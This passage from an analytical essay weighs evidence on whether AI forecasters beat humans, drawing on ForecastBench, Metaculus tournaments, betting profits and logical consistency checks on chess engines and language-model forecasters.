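| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
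| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

In the institute's own runs, AI models did little better than forecasting 50% every time when they weren't given the price. Even when they were given it, they did worse than if they had just repeated it.

Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. The analysis corrected for multiple tests by limiting the false discovery rate to 5%, where this rate is the expected share of reported differences that are due to luck. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate.

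Dominus describes this as the price that entrants were shown, but the calculation used the price on the due date, ten days newer. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843, so someone who copied the older price would have scored 0.0076 worse. The institute uses the newer price because tournament systems can look it up. That is reasonable, but it means that fewer than 442 entries may have done worse than the price they were given. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than someone copying the older price would have, though this comparison doesn't allow for luck.

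Dominus is a pseudonym, and the count of 442 comes only from that analysis. But the analysis includes its code, and its formula reproduces the institute's published score for the superforecasters.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the price, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its standard before any of the questions resolved, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out for a top score earned largely on the same questions.

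Subtracting the market's score from every forecaster's doesn't show who knows something the market doesn't. If they all answered the same questions, the ranking stays the same. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069 on 256 market questions and beat all 130 AI entries. Ranking by score relative to the market would have put GPT-4o first because it stayed closest to the price it had been given.

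In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research, whose researchers develop forecasting systems, tried to measure directly what a forecaster knows beyond the market price. The researchers first fit a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone. They then add the forecaster's probability and measure how much the average log score improves. A forecaster who only copies the price adds nothing. Any extra variable improves the fit slightly by chance, so the researchers subtract the expected size of that improvement, 1/(2*N*) for *N* questions.

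Over 25 rounds between 2024 and 2026, the AI models that the institute ran itself improved the log score by an average of about 0.001 per question, and newer models did no better than older ones. The superforecasters improved it by 0.091. By comparison, saying 80% instead of 70% when 80% is right improves the expected log score by 0.026. On just the 56 market questions that superforecasters had answered, the gap between people and AI models was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

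The superforecasters probably knew things that the price didn't reflect, but some of that may just have been newer information. They made their forecasts up to ten days after the institute recorded the price, so they had more news to draw on. On the 56 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.131 and the superforecaster median had 0.087, a lead of 0.044. Dominus found a lead of only 0.017 against the price on the due date, on nearly the same questions. Many of the AI models had no access to recent news. Systems from outside developers, some of which search the web, added 0.004 on average, but that result depended heavily on a single round. The human result also comes from one round, so we can't tell from it whether people in 2026 would add as much.

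### Which human standard to use

The superforecaster median is the strongest human standard available on ForecastBench, where it did better than both the public and the market price. Choosing another standard would make the test easier or harder.

It is hard to identify the **best individual** forecaster to use as the opponent. Vaticinus Research lists 23 superforecasters who each answered at least 20 of the market questions. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.013 to 0.198, and the best score came from someone who answered only 20. The two who answered almost every question scored 0.099 and 0.102, worse than the median's 0.087. A judge should therefore choose the person based on an earlier record, as the Good Judgment Project did.

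The top AI systems now combine several forecasts, as a crowd's median does, so the complaint that the median is an unfair opponent for a single model matters less for them. Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, and xAI's early 2026 entry averaged eight forecasts from one model. A judge could make the crowd's median harder to beat by correcting it for excessive caution, as Alur and colleagues did.

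A team that discusses questions and updates its forecasts is probably the hardest human standard to beat, judging by the Good Judgment Project's experiments. It is also the most expensive. The superforecasters in ForecastBench had some of the benefits of a team, but only a few days for discussion and an average of eight forecasts per question. An AI system that beats their median might still lose to a good team.

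The **market price** is free, stays current and is available for thousands of questions, so comparisons with it can detect much smaller differences than a single round with 39 people can. But many important questions have no market. The price also changes over time, so the judge has to choose which day's price to use, and a difference of ten days had a large effect on the superforecasters' lead. AI systems can also trade, so the price may gradually stop being a purely human standard.

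**People assisted by AI** may forecast better than people or AI alone. Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI, though its post gives no data on the combination's accuracy. The institute expects that superforecasters may improve by using language models. If participants in a new round use AI, a tie would no longer show that the AI system has only matched human ability, because some of that ability came from AI. If the organisers forbid it, the participants may not be working as they normally would. The organisers could run one group with AI and one without, but they would need twice as many superforecasters.

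Comparing the AI system with each group would answer a different question. "Superhuman" usually means better than people who work without AI. Someone deciding whether to keep paying superforecasters needs to know whether they can still improve the AI system's forecasts. Vaticinus Research's method could test this with the AI system's forecast in place of the market price. The judge would predict outcomes from the AI system's forecasts alone, then add the people's forecasts and check whether the predictions get better on new questions. People could pass this test even if they were less accurate than the AI system, as long as they knew something it had missed.

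## Head-to-head tournaments and betting profits

ForecastBench has to compare today's AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Metaculus avoids this by paying professionals to answer new questions in the same season as the bots. Its contest series, now called FutureEval, began in 2024. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) explains how the spring 2026 season worked.

Between January and April, bots forecast on 297 questions that Metaculus later scored. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. Metaculus picked about a third of the questions at random and also gave them to ten professionals chosen for their records on the site. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had to answer in the last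 90 minutes of that period, and neither group could see the other's forecasts.

Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus compared the teams with a head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

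If the bots forecast 70% and the professionals forecast 80%, the bots score −13 if the event happens and +41 if it doesn't. The bots' average score over many questions is 100 times the difference between the two teams' average log scores. A negative average means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
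| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the professionals did. The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

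We can learn much less from the change between spring and summer 2026. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, but, as on ForecastBench, a high p-value doesn't show that the two sides are equally good. The summer interval in the table, which is derived from that p-value, is wider than the spring one, so the summer score is weaker evidence that the teams are close, even though it is closer to zero.

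The average across the two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, is about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. When the right probability is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect to lead one who says 70% by 2.6 points. The professionals could therefore still lead the bots by that much, but a bot lead of that size is unlikely.

### Winning most questions without winning the contest

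In spring 2026, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Counting only wins would probably make the professionals look clearly better.

Counting wins is a bad way to compare forecasters because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 85%. On Metaculus's scale, the second forecaster will score 6 points higher than the first 80% of the time and 29 points lower the other 20%. Over many such questions, the second forecaster would win most of them but score about 1 point lower per question on average.

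The spring result also varied by question type. The bot team averaged −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but +3.5 on numeric questions. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

Bots also have an advantage unrelated to foresight on questions whose answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries. Forecasters answer these questions by spreading probability over a range. A bot can put all its probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals between them, which raises its score. People have to draw their forecasts on a screen and can't easily do the same. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem, but it doesn't report how much the advantage affected the spring result, if at all.

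### Individuals and teams

Metaculus also ranks the professionals and bots as individuals. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. These rankings seem to conflict with the near tie between the teams.

This is probably in large part because combining forecasts helped the bots more. In spring, the best bot scored −4.5 on its own against the professional team, and teams of two to ten bots did better. Unlike the bots, the professionals could read one another's forecasts, so each already had some of the benefits of a team before Metaculus took the median.

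Adding weaker bots eventually makes a team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals. Comparing the professionals with the average AI system therefore gives a very different answer from comparing them with the best ten.

The individual ranking also depends on how many questions each entrant answered, because Metaculus adds up the scores. In spring, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen averaged 23.2 points per question, a higher average than six of the ten professionals had, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average is uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35 points. Ranking by total score keeps entrants from winning through luck on a few questions, but it combines how accurate an entrant's forecasts are with how reliably the entrant submits them.

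The team result is more useful than the ranking of many entrants for judging a claim that a forecaster is superhuman, because it is a single planned comparison. But nobody could buy or retest the bot team as a single system, because its members change from season to season and their makers can update them during the contest.

### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions on subjects such as the Nepali elections. Humans came first and second in the spring 2026 cup, and Preseen's AI system came third.

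The summer cup looked better for the bots. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives the leaders as they stood on 20 August, before the contest was over:

| Place | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel (human) | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus (human) | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

AI systems held five of the top ten places that day. Earlier in the summer, according to Alexander, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. The autumn cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the cup results to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI systems are as good as human forecasters.

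Cup points measure something different from FutureEval's head-to-head score. Metaculus compares each forecaster with everyone else on a question for as long as the question is open, then adds up the results. Two habits therefore matter a great deal:

- **Answering everything.** Someone who averages 15 points on 50 questions gets 750 points. Someone who averages 25 points on half as many questions gets 625.
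- **Updating.** Suppose everyone says 60% at first, and news halfway through moves everyone but one person to 95%. If the event happens, that person trails the others by 46 points for half the time, and so by 23 points overall, although their first forecast was just as good.

Most people don't put in that much work. Of the 1,130 people in the spring cup, only about 54 forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. A simple bot that Metaculus built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd, which put it in the top 3% of all entrants but the bottom half of the active ones.

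Bots can easily do thorough research. De Neufville says that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. De Neufville also says that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. This helps anyone who needs up-to-date forecasts, but a win based on it wouldn't show that the bot would forecast better than a person who had read the same documents.

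With only fifty questions, luck can also strongly affect the standings. When Alexander looked at the summer standings in July, two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, while one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. If the top ten had been drawn at random from about 54 active forecasters, roughly two would have repeated. The four repeats suggest some lasting skill but are not strong evidence of it.

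### Why the results seem to conflict

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these contests. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, citing the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench. Less than two weeks later, Wilson published a report on the summer season with "Pros Beat Bots" in its title.

| Contest in 2026 | What counted | Result |
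|---|---|---|
| FutureEval teams, summer | Accuracy of one combined forecast per question | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points |
| FutureEval individuals, summer | Total score over the questions answered | Professionals took the top four places |
| Metaculus Cup, spring | Total score, including updates | Humans first and second, AI third |
| Metaculus Cup, summer (20 August) | Total score, including updates | Bots first, fourth and fifth |
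| Market Pulse (finance only) | Forecasts about markets | Preseen's bot first |

The contest results are consistent with a small difference in accuracy in either direction. When two sides are nearly equal, the winner will change from season to season. Luck can also decide who finishes first among hundreds of cup entrants, as Aldous describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's finding of parity on ForecastBench is also consistent with a small difference.

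"AI" also means different things in different comparisons. Metaculus tests language models with a simple fixed prompt and some news. In May 2026, the best of these still trailed the professionals by about 16 points, and Metaculus's straight-line projection had them catching up around June 2027. The leading bots use scaffolding, which is software that takes a model through a longer process of research and forecasting. Metaculus's *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In spring 2026, the best fixed-prompt bot came only 18th out of 173.

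Alexander wrote in July that the best humans and bots were too close to say which were better but, if forced to guess, would have put bots very slightly ahead in finance and humans very slightly ahead elsewhere. The later FutureEval results don't contradict this. No contest so far shows that a bot is more accurate than a team of professionals on a broad range of questions.

### Profit as a test

Betting can test a forecaster without a judge. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a 50% chance. A forecaster that thinks the price is wrong can buy or sell. It doesn't have to convince other traders, and it makes money in the long run only if the prices are wrong in the way it expects.

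The link between profit and accuracy is exact if the forecaster uses the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p* and the price is *q*, with *p* higher than *q*, the rule is to stake this share of all its money:

(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

Suppose the true chance is 60% and the price is 50%. The forecaster stakes 0.1/0.5, or 20% of its money. If the event happens, the bet multiplies its wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and if not, by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In general, a win multiplies wealth by *p*/*q* and a loss by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The likelihood test multiplies these same ratios together to compare two forecasters, and here the market price takes the place of the second forecaster.

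The logarithm of the forecaster's wealth therefore grows by the amount by which its log score beats the price's. In the example, the average growth per bet is:

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020

This is about 2% per bet. After 100 consecutive bets like this, the forecaster will typically have about 7.5 times its starting money. But it still has about an 18% chance of having lost money, so even a ten-point advantage takes many bets to show.

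A forecaster who knows more than the market can still lose money by being overconfident. If an event has a 60% chance and the market price is 50%, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% will stake 40% of their money and lose about 0.2% per bet on average. They are right that the price is too low, but their estimate is about as far from the truth as the price is.

The limit on lucky leads in the likelihood test therefore applies to profits too. If the prices are right, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying its money by 1,000, so a large enough profit is strong evidence that the prices were wrong. It is weaker evidence that the bettor forecasts better than the best humans, because some prices are easy to beat.

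### What AI forecasting companies say they have earned

Alexander reports two claims that founders of AI forecasting companies made about their own companies' results, and he believes both. Preseen's founder said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. FutureSearch's founder said the company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which is designed to make money whether the market as a whole rises or falls. FutureSearch also claimed to have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

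Survivorship is one possible explanation, since people who lose $35 are less likely to tell a writer about it at a conference. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies it by about 57,000, so if Kalshi's prices were right, each person who tried would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of succeeding. If 100,000 people had tried, one or two might have succeeded by luck. Probably far fewer people have built AI systems to bet on Kalshi, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation if the figures are accurate. The argument against luck is weaker for the stock market claim, because a 25% gain is small enough to be luck, as Alexander says. Judging that claim would require knowing how much the portfolio's value usually varies and how many other strategies the company tried.

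**Thin markets**, in which little money changes hands, better explain the size of Preseen's gain. A forecaster with a ten-point advantage would need about 540 Kelly bets at even odds to turn $35 into $2 million, or two to three a day for seven months. But near the end, each bet would be about $400,000, which would move the price in most small markets. When Alexander asked whether the founder could multiply the money by the same factor again, the founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money and competitors with similar systems were arriving. This suggests that the profit came partly from prices that few careful people had checked. Beating such prices doesn't show that a system would beat a superforecaster who looked at the same question.

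A trader can profit from speed with hardly any forecasting. If officials announce a result and the price takes ten minutes to adjust, a program that buys within seconds will make money by reading the news. A judge could check for this by recalculating the profit as if each bet had been made an hour later, at the price available then, and attributing any profit that disappears to speed.

Betting profits also depend on diligence, so a forecaster can earn far more than a more accurate rival by finding and making more bets. Alexander points out that a person may need hours to find and study a mispriced market, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Suppose a person has a ten-point advantage over the price and makes five bets a week at even odds, while an AI has a five-point advantage and makes 100. Under the Kelly rule,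 the person's money typically grows by about 11% a week and the AI's by about 65%.

Fees, by contrast, hide skill. In the 60% example, a fee of 2 cents per contract raises the cost from 50 to 52 cents and cuts growth from 2.0% to 1.3% per bet. If the true chance were 51%, the forecaster couldn't profit from knowing it. Failing to make money is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is no better than the market.

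Bettors also choose which questions to answer. A system could be less accurate than the market on most questions and still make money by betting only on the few where it has good reason to think the price is wrong. This skill is useful, but it doesn't make the system superhuman across the full set of questions.

Researchers can remove that choice by fixing the questions and forecast times in advance. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that adds 20 prediction-market events a day and has every AI model forecast them on a schedule. The models all get the same news and current prices. The benchmark then calculates what each model would have earned by betting, along with its Brier score and calibration. The results up to October 2025 included what the researchers call promising market returns, but the models took in new information more slowly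 than the market as events neared resolution.

These bets were hypothetical, so the returns leave out any effect that real bets would have had on the price. Many of the bets are also related, because the 1,367 events contained 72,136 markets. The question of who will win the NBA championship, for example, has a market for each team.

### The Federal Reserve test

Interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a harder test of whether AI can beat a market, because many well-informed people bet on them. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on these decisions, according to Good Judgment, which employs the superforecasters. The comparison was a backtest starting with the November 2024 meeting, with controls to stop the AI from using later information.

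Good Judgment reports that the AI did about as well as the market but no better. According to its own explanations, the AI relied heavily on trackers based on market prices before the April 2026 meeting. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from futures prices. This explains the result, because a system that stays close to the price will score about the same as the price and have few chances to profit from it.

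Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The Fed cut rates. With the market at 92%, the superforecasters scored better than the market by 0.0064 on the Brier score and 0.083 on the log score.

One such success is weak evidence. If the right probability was 92%, someone who said 100% would still beat the market 92% of the time. The other 8% of the time, they would lose everything they owned if they bet by the Kelly rule. Since the Fed usually meets eight times a year, the test can have covered only a little over a dozen decisions by mid-2026. If the right probability were typically 95% and the market were off by five points, the test would need about 600 independent decisions by the earlier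 sample-size formula, or 75 years of meetings.

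## Checking forecasts for consistency before outcomes are known

Tournaments and betting both need outcomes, and a judge may have to wait years for enough of them. Consistency checks can find some errors as soon as a forecaster makes its forecasts. Fluri and colleagues point out that a judge who can't grade a forecast can still see when two forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A judge who knew nothing about the teams could see that these can't both be right, because a team has to get through the group stage to win.

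The judge in the opening case can't tell whether 90% is too high, but could ask separately for the probability that the event will not happen. If the forecaster says 25%, at least one of its two forecasts is wrong, though the judge can't tell which. If it says 10%, the judge learns only that the two forecasts are consistent.

### Contradictions in superhuman chess programs

Fluri and colleagues tried the idea on chess because programs already play it far better than people. Leela Chess Zero, one of these programs, rates each position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). An amateur can't tell whether a rating is right, but the rules of chess imply that some positions should have the same rating:

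- If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result.
- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.
- If White and Black swap positions, the game is the same with the colours reversed.
- If the program plays the move it considers best, its rating should hardly change.

This table shows how often Leela's two ratings differed by more than a given amount:

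| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale. Such failures were rare, occurring in about 180 of the 200,000 rotated or reflected positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

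Letting Leela search eight times as many possibilities reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. A method that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as random sampling. Stockfish, another superhuman program, also failed every kind of check.

These results show that a novice can find mistakes in a system that no human can beat, and that a system can contradict itself and still be superhuman. A judge who finds a contradiction should therefore distrust the forecasts involved, but can't conclude that the forecaster is worse than human forecasters.

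### Early results in forecasting

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues ran similar checks on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. One pair asked whether more than half of the US Senate would be women in 2035, and whether half or less would be. The researchers gave each contradiction a size from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it was above 0.2:

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
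|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third row includes sports records. The men's 100-metre world record can't get slower, but some of the models' forecasts for successive years showed it getting slower.

GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, but the test for that rule was stricter. The rule gives two ways to calculate the chance that two events both happen, and the researchers scored each violation as the square root of the gap between the two answers. A gap of four percentage points therefore counted as a strong violation, compared with 20 points for an event and its opposite.

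### Three checks and their formulas

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks. If F(*P*) is the probability that a forecaster gives to *P*, three of the main ones are:

- **Negation:** F(*P*) + F(not *P*) = 1.
- **Consequence:** if *P* implies *Q*, then F(*P*) ≤ F(*Q*). The Argentina forecasts break this rule.
- **Conditional probability:** F(*P*) × F(*Q* if *P*) = F(*P* and *Q*).

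One of their examples is about whether the US will pass a law on the use of AI in energy management and whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy, both before 2028. A forecaster that gives the US law a 20% chance, and the Canadian policy a 50% chance if the US law passes, should give a 10% chance to both happening.

Nobody can score the forecast about Canada if the US law doesn't pass. The conditional check is useful because it compares that forecast with the other two in the formula, which can be scored whether or not the law passes.

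Paleka and colleagues had one language model write the related questions and another check that the intended logical relation held. They then put each question to the forecaster separately, because a forecaster that sees an event and its opposite side by side can easily make its probabilities add up to 100%.

### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it allows

To compare contradictions of different kinds, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market. Their arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that a trader could guarantee by changing those prices. The trader's profit from moving a price from *a* to *b* is ln(*b*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't. This is how much better *b* scores than *a* on the log score.

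Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrat a 60% chance of winning a presidential election and the Republican also 60%, and nobody else can win. The trader moves both prices to 50%. The results are:

- on the winner, ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182
- on the loser, ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.223

The trader gains 0.041 whoever wins, and no other pair of prices guarantees more. In general, if the forecaster gives *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

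−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the trader's profit is at least 0.01, which is about what forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite allow. Forecasts of 50% and 51% allow only 0.0001, so small random differences hardly count. Contradictions count for more near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but they allow a profit of 0.057. In the example with two laws, giving 20% instead of 10% to both happening allows a profit of 0.020.

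*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a simpler measure, in which prices stay fixed but the trader's bets can total at most $1. In the election example, the trader bets 50 cents against each candidate. The bet against the winner loses 20 cents and the bet against the loser gains 30, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of 10 cents. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a guaranteed profit is impossible exactly when all the forecasts are consistent with a single set of probabilities. A judge can therefore test a large group of related forecasts at once instead of applying each rule separately.

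### Why a contradiction lowers the score

A judge can sometimes prove before an election that different forecasts would score better. If a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning, the average Brier score is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 whoever wins. Giving each candidate 50% would improve the score to 0.25, since lower Brier scores are better.

On a graph with the Democrat's chance on one axis and the Republican's on the other, the two possible results are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all consistent forecasts lie on the line between them. Moving a forecast from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on that line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both results.

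If the two forecasts add up to 100% plus an excess *e*, subtracting *e*/2 from each improves the average Brier score by (*e*/2)². The gain of 0.01 in the example equals a perfect forecaster's expected lead over someone who is 10 points off. Correcting an excess of 10 points improves the score by only 0.0025.

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For the Brier score, the log score and similar strictly proper scores, any set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability has a consistent alternative that scores better whatever the outcomes. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to scores that are not calculated by adding up a separate score for each question.

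A judge can't use the theorem to work out which consistent forecasts are most accurate. Of the pairs that add up to 100%, only those within about one percentage point of 50/50 are certain to score better than 60/60. A 60/40 forecast would score much better than 60/60 if the Democrat won but worse if the Republican did.

Predd and colleagues also prove that any other set of forecasts will score worse than a consistent set in at least one possible outcome. This is true even if the consistent forecasts are very bad, such as 1% for a candidate who is almost certain to win a two-person race and 99% for the opponent.

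### How well consistency predicted accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether forecasters with fewer contradictions were also more accurate. They used 15 forecasters built from eight language models of 2024, and left out any that scored worse than always saying 50%. One set of 242 questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another 1,000 were generated from news articles. The table gives the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score, so a positive number means that forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate:

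| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on "*P* and *Q*" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Limits on "*P* or *Q*" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.92 is probably partly luck, because it is the highest of 40 that the researchers calculated for individual checks. The negative correlations may be luck too, since with at most 14 forecasters left in the analysis, a correlation of −0.36 has a 95% interval from about −0.75 to 0.21. Several forecasters also used the same model with different prompts, so they provided less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated forecasters would have.

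Another problem is that more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second. The ten consistency checks together predicted the Brier score only slightly better than this exam, which involves no forecasting, though the conditional check predicted it much better on both sets. To find out whether consistency reveals anything beyond general ability, a tester would have to compare systems that do equally well on such exams.

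Paleka and colleagues hope that consistency can help compare forecasters on distant questions, and they built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Their evidence comes from questions that resolved between May and August 2024 and from models that were worse than today's best. The relationship between consistency and accuracy may be different among systems close to or above the human standard. A judge also can't use a correlation across models to work out how few contradictions a system must have to beat people.

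### What passing the checks proves

A forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and consequence. It fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. It also fails a similar check with three events, and one that requires F(*P* or *Q*) to equal F(*P*) + F(*Q* but not *P*). On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy when inconsistency was scored by the arbitrage measure. A judge should therefore give them more weight than the checks that a forecaster can pass by always saying 50%.

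A forecaster could pass all ten checks without knowing anything about the events. They could invent a probability for every possible combination of events and calculate all their forecasts from that list. The forecasts would be consistent even if the invented probabilities were completely wrong. Andrews makes the same point about de Finetti's theorem, which guarantees only that some set of probabilities agrees with the forecasts.

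Yang and colleagues tested models on Prophet Arena, the prediction-market benchmark, for two kinds of consistency. They checked whether each model's probabilities added up to 100% when exactly one outcome could happen, and whether they were in the right order when one outcome implied another. For instance, Bitcoin can't be more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. The models of 2025 scored between 0.993 and 0.996 out of 1 on the first check and between 0.901 and 0.999 on the second. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on the first check, but its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst of all the models and worse than forecasting 50% every time.

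These high scores also depended on the benchmark having each model forecast all the outcomes of an event together. Models do much worse when they answer related questions separately. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites, 27% of the consequence checks and 41% of the conditional checks.

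*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer model, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, which could search the web. When it forecast an event and its opposite separately, the squared distance between the sum of the two probabilities and 100% averaged 0.047. That is slightly worse than the 60/60 election forecast, which would score 0.04. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, the average was 0.224, which corresponds to a total about 47 percentage points away from 100%.

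Much of this inconsistency came from random variation between runs. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs for each question, the negation error fell by 76% and the Brier score improved by 6.6%. Random variation makes forecasts both less consistent and less accurate, which is one reason consistency and accuracy tend to go together.

### Making forecasts consistent

Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4's forecasts more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong contradictions between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 questions. That rise may be due to chance, but the prompt clearly didn't fix this second kind of contradiction.

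Paleka and colleagues built a system that used the arbitrage calculation to correct forecasts. For each question, it generated related ones, collected GPT-4o mini's forecasts on all of them, and found the consistent prices that gave the trader the largest guaranteed profit. It then used the price for the original question as its forecast. The system reduced the kinds of contradiction it was built to correct, but it didn't reliably reduce other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate. The researchers tried only three of the ten checks because the method was expensive to run.

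This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which guarantees a better score over the whole group of questions but not on each one. Changing 60/60 to 50/50 improves the average score but worsens the forecast for whichever candidate wins. If the judge had asked only about the Democrat, and the Democrat had won, the change would have worsened the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.25.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest correction that makes these forecasts consistent changes both to 45%. If the right probabilities were 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. An automatic correction would be the same in both cases, but the reasons behind the two forecasts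 might show which was better informed.

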